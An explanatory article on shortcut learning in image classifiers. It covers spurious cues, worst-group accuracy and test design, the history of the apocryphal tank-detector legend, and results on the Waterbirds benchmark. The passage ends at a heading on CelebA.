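# Shortcut learning: models that fail on rare but legitimate combinations

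## What a shortcut is and how a rare combination exposes it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets most inputs right by relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer, such as the background of a photograph. The model scores well on the usual tests but goes wrong on ordinary inputs where that cue is missing. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected examples from image recognition, language processing, game-playing and hiring software, and argued that many failures researchers had treated separately were instances of shortcut learning. More recently, *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the problem as quite common across machine learning benchmarks.

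Animals also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues, citing a private communication, describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

The usual machine-learning example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a model to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the collection stand in green pasture, and most of the camels stand in desert. The model learns to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

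In this example, the ground is a *cue*, a property of the input that usually accompanies the right answer but does not make it right. The animal is the *intended feature*, the property that the designers want the model to use. The link between the ground and the label is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical relationship that holds in most of the data but can fail in legitimate cases. A *shortcut* is a learned decision rule that relies on a cue instead of the intended feature.

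*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explicitly distinguishes a spurious correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it, which is the shortcut. A collection of photographs may contain dozens of spurious correlations, but a given model may exploit only some of them, as *UNMASK* (2026) points out.

Cows really do often stand on grass, so calling that correlation "spurious" needs some explanation. In statistics, the word means that a correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, coded 65 papers and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers called a correlation spurious when it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not something a person would have used, or did harm. All of these criteria depend on what somebody wants from the model. If the developer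 wanted to sort photographs by habitat, the grass would be the intended feature and the animal would be the spurious cue.

Some cues, like the pasture, come from the world, and others come from how people gathered the data. If one photographer supplied all the cow pictures and signed each one, the signature would predict "cow" in that collection and nowhere else.

### A thousand photographs

Suppose the developer has 1,000 photographs, divided like this:

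| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 475 | 25 |
| Camels | 25 | 475 |

Each cell is a *group*, which consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the cue. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) uses groups of this kind, including in its Waterbirds dataset of birds on land and water. The cows on sand and the camels on grass, 50 examples in total, are *rare combinations*, pairings of label and cue that are uncommon in the training data but are part of the model's intended use.

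UNMASK counts a label and an attribute as correlated when the probability of the label given the attribute differs from the probability of the label overall. Half of the photographs show cows, but 475 of the 500 photographs with grass do, so grass raises the probability of "cow" from 50% to 95%. A hump would easily pass the same test. This test identifies properties that predict the label, but the designers still have to decide which of them are cues.

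*Ordinary training* adjusts the model to minimise its average loss over the training data, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is on one example. With n examples, inputs x and labels y, a model f and a loss ℓ, the quantity to minimise is

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The formula has no term for the ground. Every photograph has equal weight, so the 50 rare ones together supply a twentieth of the average, and the common groups dominate, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) observes. (Why training should prefer the cue, when the animal is also in the picture, is a separate matter.)

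One model uses only the ground, so it labels any photograph with grass "cow" and any photograph with sand "camel". Another uses the animal and mislabels 5% of photographs, wherever the animal stands.

| Group | Share of photographs | Ground-only model | Animal-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 47.5% | 100% right | 95% right |
| Cows on sand | 2.5% | 0% right | 95% right |
| Camels on grass | 2.5% | 0% right | 95% right |
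| Camels on sand | 47.5% | 100% right | 95% right |
| **Average accuracy** | | **95%** | **95%** |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | **0%** | **95%** |

*Average accuracy* is the share of all examples that the model gets right, so each group counts in proportion to its size. For the ground-only model, it is 0.475 × 1 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.025 × 0 + 0.475 × 1 = 0.95. A model that never recognises a cow on a beach therefore has the same average accuracy as a fairly good cow-and-camel classifier. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy of any group, which is 0 for this model.

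### What a held-out test can and cannot detect

Developers normally check a model with a *held-out test*, which measures accuracy on examples chosen at random and set aside before training. If the developer sets aside 200 of the 1,000 photographs, about 190 will show a common pairing and about ten a rare one. Both models should get about 190 right.

If an animal-based model scored about 93%, a developer who picks the higher number would reject it for the ground-only model, which scores 95%. A perfect animal-based model would win with 100%, but real tasks seldom offer one for comparison, and 95% looks like a respectable result.

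Shuffling data before dividing it into training and test sets can make shortcuts harder to detect. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that data doesn't arrive shuffled; people shuffle it. For example, the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset, originally came from different writers under different conditions. The people who prepared MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets contained similar blends of writers. This makes the test a fair measure of performance on more data of the same kind, but it also destroys the information about which patterns change from one source to the next, which a developer would need to spot a shortcut.

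The held-out set still contains the ten rare photographs, and anyone who scored the groups separately would see the fault at once. The ground-only model gets none of the roughly five cows on sand right, while a model with a true accuracy of 95% would miss all five less than once in three million tries. A handful of examples is therefore enough to reveal a total failure, but not enough to detect a partial one reliably, because a model that recognises only 60% of cows on sand has about an 8% chance of getting all five right. Scoring by group also requires somebody to have thought of the ground and recorded it for each photograph.

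If the data contain only 500 cows on grass and 500 camels on sand, the rare groups are empty and can't be scored separately. Definitions differ on whether to call this a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires the cue to occur with more than one label, which excludes this case. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The objection seems right, because a cow on a beach is just as legitimate an input when the developer's data contain no examples of one.

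An *external test* uses data that other people collected, or that the developer collected separately at another place. It exposes a shortcut only to the extent that it breaks the usual pairing. The ground-only model's accuracy on any set of cows and camels on grass or sand equals the share of usual pairings in that set, so it would score 50% on a set with the four groups in equal numbers and 5% on one with the pairing reversed. But if the external photographs come from another country with similar farms and deserts, and 90% of the pairings are the usual ones, the model scores 90%, and the developer may well attribute the five-point drop to worse cameras.

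Many developers do not carry out external validation. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of systems that assess X-rays of dental implants, found no study that had done so.

Exceptions in the training data are logically enough to rule out a shortcut, but only under a much stricter standard than minimising average error. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) gives a version of the cow example in which 80% of the cows have grass behind them. Because the other 20% have no grass, grass cannot be what "cow" means. However, as the paper acknowledges, if a few pictures with no cow in them are labelled "cow" by mistake, the same reasoning starts to discard the features of cows as well.

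D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this ambiguity arises in practice. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally strong held-out scores. They retrained production-grade systems for images, medical scans, text and health records, varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that initialises the random parts of training. The resulting models scored equally well on the held-out test but differed on tests of particular behaviours. Whether such a procedure gives a developer a model that follows the intended rule therefore depends partly on luck.

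### Four kinds of decision rule

Any trained model implements a decision rule that maps inputs to answers, and Geirhos and colleagues classify these rules by the tests they pass. Their toy example is a set of small images that each show a star or a moon. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

| Kind of rule | Example | Training set | Held-out test | Test with the pairing broken |
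|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | "Star" if any pixel is white | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training image | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Intended solution | Go by shape | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Stars and moons both contain white pixels, so a rule that responds to any white pixel fails even on the training set. Performance on the training set therefore separates uninformative features from overfitting. A memorised list of training images is useless on new ones, so a held-out test separates overfitting from shortcuts. Separating a shortcut from the intended solution requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. An external test is often suitable, or the tester can construct one, here by moving the stars and moons to other corners. When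 Geirhos and colleagues did this to a standard network that had done very well on held-out images, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned the shapes' locations.

The network could not have learned from the training images that it was meant to use shape. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have firm expectations about it. They therefore ask that an out-of-distribution test have a well-defined right answer. Images of white noise differ greatly from photographs, but they have no correct answer.

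Counting white pixels is another shortcut in the toy example. It also passes the held-out test, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Randomising the size of the objects defeats this rule but not the location rule. Each out-of-distribution test rules out only the shortcuts whose pairing with the label it breaks, so a failure is much more informative than a pass. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) likewise concludes that a high score on such a test may be accidental, and that the model could still fail unexpectedly elsewhere.

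Real models do not always fit one row of the table. The ground-only rule gets 50 of the 1,000 photographs wrong, but a large network can memorise those 50 and make no training errors. Sagawa and Hashimoto found that large networks can fit their training data perfectly, with near-zero loss even on the worst group, and still do badly on some groups in new data. Such a network uses a shortcut for the common cases and overfits the rare ones, and neither problem can be detected from its perfect training score.

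### Why limits on the inputs do not remove the problem

Restricting what goes into the model is the right idea for some failures, but not for the cow on the beach, which is an unaltered photograph of exactly the kind of thing the model is for. The developer can reasonably refuse an input outside the intended use, such as a zebra shown to the cow-and-camel model, because none of the labels is correct. An attacker's input also differs from the cow photograph, because someone has altered it on purpose to make the model go wrong.

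Developers also tend to specify limits one factor at a time. The clearest examples come from self-driving cars, where engineers define an "operational design domain", the conditions under which the system should work. DGITM (2022), the French transport directorate, quotes a definition that covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain road features. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* divides atmospheric conditions into temperature, visibility, wind, clouds, precipitation and other obscuration. A similar list for the animal classifier would allow cows, camels, grass and sand. A cow on sand satisfies every item on that list, but the model fails on the combination, which the list doesn't mention. The developer could add a rule that forbids cows on sand, but only after discovering the problem, and the model would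 then no longer do its job.

The developer also cannot check every combination in advance. Twenty yes-or-no factors give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and real specifications are larger. In *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021) took twelve factors, including climate, road shape and lighting, from a table in the automotive safety standard ISO 21448. They counted 169,554,739,200 combinations before considering details such as vehicle speed or the amount of snow.

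Even a large random test set can miss many rare combinations. If a combination occurs once in 10,000 images, the chance that a test set of 10,000 images contains no example of it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. A 95% chance of including at least one example requires roughly 30,000 images, and one example gives very little information about accuracy. A single combination this rare hardly matters, but 1,000 different ones would together make up a tenth of the images the model will meet, and the test set of 10,000 would on average miss about 368 of them.

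Combinatorial testing, a method from software testing, needs fewer tests because it covers every pair or triple of values instead of every full combination. Twenty yes-or-no factors have only 760 such pairs, and a single test case covers many of them. This suits shortcuts, since the simplest ones involve one label and one cue. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that combinations of two to four inputs reveal more than 90% of software failures, though it warns that a fault may need a larger combination to appear. It is unclear whether the 90% figure applies to neural networks.

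However, the method measures only whether combinations are present. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the proportion of valid value combinations that appear in a set. The thousand photographs have full coverage because they include all four pairings of animal and ground, but the ground-only model still gets two of those pairings wrong every time. Coverage is useful when the tester also scores each pairing separately and the list of factors includes the cue. Koopman and Fratrik compiled such a list for self-driving cars in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (2019), and they accept that any such list is unlikely to be complete.

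## The tank detector: a cautionary tale without a source

The most famous example of a shortcut is a story about an army that wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. In the version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, the researchers collected 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each kind until it labelled them all correctly, then tested it on the other 100, and it got every one right. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photographs and found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

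Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) reported that almost everyone who worked on neural networks had heard some form of this story, but warned that it might be apocryphal. It probably is, since nobody has produced the network, the photographs or a report on the project, and the published versions contradict each other on nearly every detail.

### Why the held-out test passes

The researchers in the story sensibly tested the network on 100 photographs they had kept out of training. In the version by Fraser (1998), the scientists lock half the photographs in a vault for this purpose. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have had to guess, and the chance of guessing all 100 correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰. The test correctly ruled out memorisation. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so every tank in them also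 stood under a cloudy sky.

The perfect score on the held-out photographs showed that the network had learned a pattern present in both halves of the collection, and in both halves the weather matched the presence or absence of tanks. Scoring each combination of tank presence and weather separately would not have exposed the problem, because the collection contained no tanks in sunshine and no empty woods under cloud.

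The Pentagon's result also makes sense. Suppose half of its photographs show tanks. Let p be the share of the tank photographs with cloudy skies, and q the share of the empty ones. A network that answers "tank" whenever the sky is cloudy has

accuracy = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − q)

In the researchers' collection, p is 1 and q is 0, which gives 100%. If the weather is the same for both kinds of photograph, p equals q and the accuracy is 50%, whatever the weather was. But the individual answers would not look random. If the Pentagon had taken all its photographs on one grey day, the network would have answered "tank" every time. Fraser writes that the results were completely random and that nobody could work out why for a long time, which is a little hard to believe if the network was using such a simple rule.

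### The record

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern Branwen collected about two dozen versions of the story and two accounts of events in the 1960s that might have inspired it.

One of these accounts concerns a real tank detector. In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal, Neil Randall and Thomas Harley worked at the electronics company Philco on systems that screened aerial photographs for military targets. Nilsson (2010), who built neural networks himself in that decade, describes their detector in his history of AI. The film came from a U-2 reconnaissance plane flown over US Army tank manoeuvres at Fort Drum, New York. The system took a small section of a photograph, enhanced the edges and converted it to a grid of 1s and 0s. It then divided the grid into 24 overlapping blocks, and each block voted on whether it contained part of a tank. The engineers set the voting rules using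 statistics from 50 images with tanks and 50 without.

They tested the system on 100 different images, 50 with a tank and 50 without. Every image with a tank got at least 11 of the 24 votes, and no image without one got more than 7, so a cut-off of 9 votes would have sorted all 100 correctly. Nilsson points out that the task was fairly easy because the tanks were already isolated and in a standard position.

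Kanal and Randall's 1964 paper does not mention any failure. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough for the Army agency behind the project to classify the final reports. The agency then gave a group working on optical filtering the money it had promised Kanal and Randall.

The Philco engineers also processed their images in a way that makes the story's usual ending unlikely. A 1962 report by Harley, Kanal and others, which Branwen quotes, describes an operation called the Laplacian that "eliminates absolute brightness scale". In its common digital form, the Laplacian keeps only local differences by adding up the brightness of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracting four times the pixel's own. For a pixel of brightness 120 whose neighbours are all at 100, the result is 400 − 480 = −80. If the whole photograph is 50 units brighter, the change cancels out and the result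 is still 600 − 680 = −80.

A detector that receives only these differences cannot measure the total light in the scene. It might still respond to shadows, because shadows have edges and strong sunlight sharpens them. The Laplacian therefore rules out the versions of the story in which the network measures brightness, but not every version that involves the weather.

The other account from the 1960s is a recollection that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an image-processing company in Los Angeles, emailed to Yudkowsky in 2013. Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where somebody presented a "random net" that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and objected that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day. He said the net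 might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one, but he did not write that anyone had checked this.

Branwen found no version in print from the next quarter century. One of his correspondents, Chris Brew, remembers hearing the story in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. A BBC documentary series broadcast a version in November 1991.

*What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). In their version the army photographs the woods without tanks on a cloudy day and with tanks on a sunny day, and the network learns to detect shadows. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The wording is nearly identical but omits "the legend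 of", as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither text cites a source. The story isn't in the earlier edition of Dreyfus's book, published in 1972.

Later writers mostly passed the story on with a warning. In 1994 Fernando Pereira told it on RISKS, an online digest about computer hazards, and asked whether it had happened or was just "urban folklore". A chemistry paper by Goodacre, Neal and Kell that year credited it to the BBC programme *Horizon*. Fraser set it in the 1980s and added the vault.

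In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never found an original source for the parable and that it might or might not be fact. He used it to warn against giving an advanced AI its goals by training it on examples, since the AI might learn a different goal that fits the same examples. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, an online post that quotes his version, prompted a search for the origin. The person who posted it recalled seeing the source online but could not find it again. One commenter suggested a set of military images collected at Fort Carson in 1993 as the origin, but others pointed out that the Dreyfus brothers had told the story in 1992.

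Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told two stories of this kind in a 2011 interview. In the first, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early type of neural network, to distinguish the sheet music of Bach chorales from that of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in a lower corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. He guessed that the perceptron was using this difference, and his friend checked and confirmed it. In the second story, a perceptron at "one of our research institutions" distinguished photographs of forests with camouflaged tanks from photographs of forests without them, because somebody had developed the two rolls of film differently. Minsky had found the fault in the chorales himself, but he gave no name, place or date for the tank story.

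Blay Whitby, in a 2012 introduction to AI, calls the story an urban myth and then retells it. In his version, the network answers "tank" for a picture in which a sand dune completely hides the tank, and the younger researchers start thinking about a Nobel Prize. In 2017 the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio told the *New York Times* a version in which the task was to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The article was about software that guessed people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces.

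| Version | Pictures to tell apart | Supposed cue | How the fault came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin, recalling the 1960s | A field with and without tanks | Brightness (tanks in sun) | He suspected it during the talk |
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Shadows (tanks in sun) | New pictures from the same woods |
| Pereira, 1994 | Scenes with and without tanks | Average brightness | New pictures from the client |
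| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Colour of the sky (tanks under cloud) | New pictures for the Pentagon |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Forest with and without tanks | Cloudy or sunny day (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | Development of the film | The researchers found out within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | A firing range with and without tanks | Angle of the shadows (tanks in the morning) | A hidden tank that the network "found" |
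| Poggio, 2017 | American and Russian tanks | Brightness (American tanks in sun) | Analysts worked it out later |

Some versions leave out the successful held-out test, which changes what the story illustrates. Andrew Ilachinski (2001) writes that the network learned every image in its database and then did no better than chance on other images. Dennis Polis (2012) writes that it failed on the first new photographs. Failure on the first unseen examples is the usual symptom of overfitting, but Ilachinski and Polis both blame the light or the weather. That explanation works only if the new photographs came from a separate collection in which the tanks and the weather were no longer correlated. A reader of either version could easily conclude that holding back some of the original photographs would have caught the fault.

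### Branwen's reconstruction

Branwen suggests that Kanal and Randall presented their detector at a meeting, where Fredkin raised an objection that nobody could answer on the spot. In his account, somebody who thought it a good point repeated it, and the possible flaw became an actual one in the retelling. The Philco group never published a rebuttal because the Army had classified their work and the funding had gone elsewhere. People who passed the story on had to invent how the researchers discovered the problem, which is why the endings differ so much. Eventually a version reached Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, and his book made it famous.

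The Philco project, its test results and its image processing are all documented. Fredkin's email is also real, though he wrote it from memory fifty years later. The rest is Branwen's inference, including the claim that the talk Fredkin heard was about the Philco detector.

Some evidence supports that link. Nilsson's references show that Kanal and Randall gave a paper on tank detection at an electronics convention in Los Angeles in August 1964. Fredkin remembered the same city, and the date is about forty-eight and a half years before his email. (Branwen puts the talk slightly earlier, between 1960 and 1963.) The Philco experiment also used 50 images of each kind for training and 50 for testing, the same numbers as in Fraser's and Yudkowsky's versions. But neither Fredkin nor the Dreyfus brothers give any numbers, so if the figures do come from Philco, they must have reached those versions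 some other way. They are also the sort of round figures that a storyteller would make up.

Fredkin's phrase "random net" doesn't describe the Philco system well. Its designers had fixed the layout of the blocks and calculated the weights from statistics, whereas perceptrons of the period were typically wired at random. So Fredkin could have been listening to a different group.

Branwen thinks this possibility unlikely, because tanks do not seem to have been a major subject of early neural network research and other projects would have left reports behind. However, there were several such projects, and some of their reports have turned up. Nilsson writes that his laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs with its MINOS networks. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) quotes a declassified 1966 contract document that lists automatic target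 recognition systems for the Army and the Air Force as well as MINOS II. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966), also declassified, describes experiments in which a trainable classifier had to separate tanks from background, but the contractor's name is blacked out. Philco remains the best of several candidates for the talk.

Branwen also concludes that the Philco researchers could not have had the problem in the story, because they had built their dataset correctly. This goes too far, because they used a held-out test, and a system relying on a good shortcut would have passed it just as easily. Neither Branwen nor Nilsson mentions a test on film from anywhere else. Branwen's more cautious remark, that he can't see how the system could have relied on overall brightness, is much better supported.

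Kaufman offers reasons to doubt the story that do not depend on who gave the talk. The earliest written versions already call it a legend or possibly apocryphal. The story also lets listeners feel superior to the experts of the day, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Kaufman adds that many people must have worked on such projects, but none has come forward to set the record straight. This last argument is weaker than it looks, since the military classified at least some of the work.

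### What Dreyfus took the story to prove

The Dreyfus brothers used the story in an argument about generalisation. They start from the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer, though most people agree on which is simple and reasonable. Similarly, many rules fit a network's training examples equally well. If the network picks an unexpected one, the brothers write, we could say that it has failed to generalise, or equally that it has been using a different definition all along. They conclude that a network will share our sense of what counts as a reasonable generalisation only if it also shares the brain's size, architecture and initial connections, and has a human upbringing. Dreyfus's book says more briefly that the network must share our common-sense understanding of the world.

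The premise is sound, and it is close to the later point by Geirhos and colleagues that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. The conclusion is much stronger than the story could support, even if it were all true. Adding an equal number of photographs of tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine would have made the weather useless as a cue, without giving the network any common sense. It is also not obvious that a human would have done better with the same information. Fredkin noticed the weather from his seat, and someone sorting the two piles of photographs without being told about tanks might well have noticed it before the tanks.

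The brothers' remark about architecture has some merit, however. Branwen observes that convolutional networks, the standard type for images when he was writing, tend by design to respond more to edges and shapes than to overall brightness. Their designers took that idea partly from the brain.

### The dispute over retelling it

Fraser ends his version by conceding that the story may be apocryphal "but it doesn't really matter". He thinks it perfectly illustrates the problem that nobody can tell how a network of more than a few dozen neurons reaches its answers.

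Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story. He argues that fiction already has too much influence on discussions of AI, and that nobody can learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is. Researchers who build tools for finding shortcuts need real failures to test them on. He also worries that the story makes neural networks sound like toys whose mistakes are always funny and easy to diagnose. There is some evidence that stories like this do harm. Shortly before telling the tank story, Defense One reported that sceptics pointed to neural networks' failures in order to limit their funding, and that one researcher avoided the term "neural network" when he discussed money.

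The literal story also seems unlikely to repeat itself. Branwen, writing about the networks of 2017, lists several common practices that would make it less likely. Developers standardise the brightness of their images and train on artificially lightened and darkened copies. They usually start from a network already trained on a million varied photographs. A military user would also want to know where in the picture the tank is, and a network that measures only brightness couldn't locate it.

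More broadly, Branwen argues that the tank story exaggerates the problem of biased datasets. If the problem were serious and common, he says, people could point to plenty of real systems it had made entirely useless, and would not need a fifty-year-old fiction. He cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained classifiers on one image collection and tested them on another. The score of a car detector fell sharply, from 57% to 36%, but stayed well above zero. Branwen adds that the problem tends to be self-limiting, because a model's mistakes supply new examples for the next round of training. He would rather people worried about systems that pursue the wrong objective, which more data will not fix.

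A shortcut can matter even if it doesn't make a model "entirely useless", because the average score can drop only modestly while the model fails on nearly every cow on a beach. Mistakes also improve the next model only if somebody notices them and supplies the right answers. Branwen's point about real examples is more convincing, particularly because true stories get garbled too. For example, people often describe a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow as an accident, though its makers built it badly on purpose.

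The tank story also has an official-looking entry in the AI Incident Database, which in July 2026 still listed it as Incident 29, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, and described it as "potentially apocryphal". The entry names the US government as both the alleged developer and the alleged victim. It dates the incident to 20 September 2011, the day on which a commenter quoted by Branwen wrote that he had been unable to track the story down. The three reports attached to it include Branwen's debunking and a 2022 list of former incidents that the database had converted to "issues" after changing its definition of an incident. An automatic classifier has filed the case under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which seems a poor fit for a story about a model that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks.

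Branwen lists possible replacements for the tank story, though he doubts some of them, such as the skin-cancer classifiers that respond to rulers and ink. In one example from the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own vehicles to train dogs to attack German tanks. The dogs then sought out Soviet tanks instead, apparently because they recognised the fuel. In a more recent example, entrants in a competition to identify fish from photographs found that they could predict the species from the boat. A model that had done very well at first then failed on the organisers' validation set.

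The closest real counterpart to the tank story comes from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who describes it as his own mistake. His group wanted to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials, stored in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed them one box at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, where bubbles formed in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then the group made a saliency map, an image that marks which pixels most affect a model's answer, and found that the classifier was using the bubble patterns instead of the insects.

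Dietterich wrote that he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the original was apocryphal. His account is brief and informal, but unlike the tank story it comes from a named person who was there, and it explains how the cue got into the data. It also suggests randomising even when one doesn't know what one is controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many classes of insect, even if nobody had thought of bubbles in advance.

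## Waterbirds: a dataset built around rare combinations

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues deliberately built a cue into Waterbirds, like the one Dietterich's students had put into their photographs by accident, so they knew exactly which images broke the usual pairing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023) calls Waterbirds the most commonly used benchmark for spurious correlations. A benchmark is a shared dataset and score that researchers use to compare methods.

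The birds come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with an outline of each bird. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and everything else as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a background from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

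In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have their usual background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the sizes of all four groups, which add up to 4,795 images:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

Waterbirds on land are the smallest group partly because the dataset has fewer waterbirds than landbirds. When one of these birds is hard to identify, the forest background and the class imbalance (77% of the training birds are landbirds) both make a network more likely to classify it as a landbird. Accuracy on this group therefore reflects the class imbalance as well as how much the network relies on backgrounds.

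Unlike the training set, the validation set (used to choose settings such as the length of training) and the test set have half of each class on land and half on water. This gives the test set about ten times as many waterbirds on land as the training proportions would, so it measures accuracy on them much more precisely.

A plain average over the balanced test set would give the rare combinations half the weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead measure the accuracy on each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

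average accuracy = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water)

The result estimates what an ordinary held-out test would have shown.

### Results of ordinary training

Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network already trained on other photographs, and tried ordinary training in three ways. The first run used standard settings and lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. The second made the weight penalty 10,000 times stronger. This penalty is a term added to the loss that grows with the square of the network's parameters, and it discourages the network from fitting every oddity in the data. The third run stopped after one epoch.

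| Ordinary training | Average, training | Average, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.6% | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| One epoch | 86.2% | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

A rule that used only the background would correctly classify the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water, for an average accuracy of 95.0%. The standard network beats this by 2.3 points and the penalised network by 0.7, while the one-epoch network does worse. The average scores alone are not enough to be confident that any of these networks learned much about birds.

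The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has little influence on average accuracy. It makes up 56/4,795 of the total weight, or 1.17%, so even raising its accuracy from 0% to 100% would raise the average by only 1.17 points. The standard network's 40% error rate on this group lowers the average by 0.40 × 1.17 = 0.47 points. Eliminating those errors would raise the average from 97.3% to about 97.8%, a change the developers could easily mistake for noise.

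There are only two possible answers, so tossing a coin would get 50% of the waterbirds on land right. The standard network does only slightly better. The other two do far worse, which means the forest background pushed them toward the wrong answer.

These figures also depend on the details of training. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over several settings and chose the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, ordinary training reached 63.7%. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% with the same kind of network and the same group sizes, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images and choosing when to stop by accuracy on the validation set. Some of a large reported improvement over ordinary training may therefore come from a weak baseline.

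### Perfect on the training images

The standard network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but misclassified four out of ten new images of waterbirds on land. Like a cow-and-camel network that memorises its 50 exceptions, it probably used the background for the common images and overfitted the rare ones. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial data. Each example has one genuine feature, one spurious feature on a larger scale, and many columns of random noise. An ordinary classifier relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise to fit the examples where that feature indicated the wrong class.

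The other two training runs support this explanation. The strong penalty and the early stop both make it harder to memorize individual images, and in both runs the failure shows up in the training set. The worst-group training accuracies were 35.7% and 7.1%, or 20 and 4 of the 56 waterbirds on land. A developer who scored these networks by group on the training images would see the problem.

However, memorising the exceptions did not make the network worse at recognising new ones. The standard network classified 60.0% of the worst group's test images correctly, compared with 21.3% and 6.7% for the networks that had memorised less. So it must have learned something from the 56 images that carried over to new ones, presumably something about the birds.

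### Blond hair in CelebA

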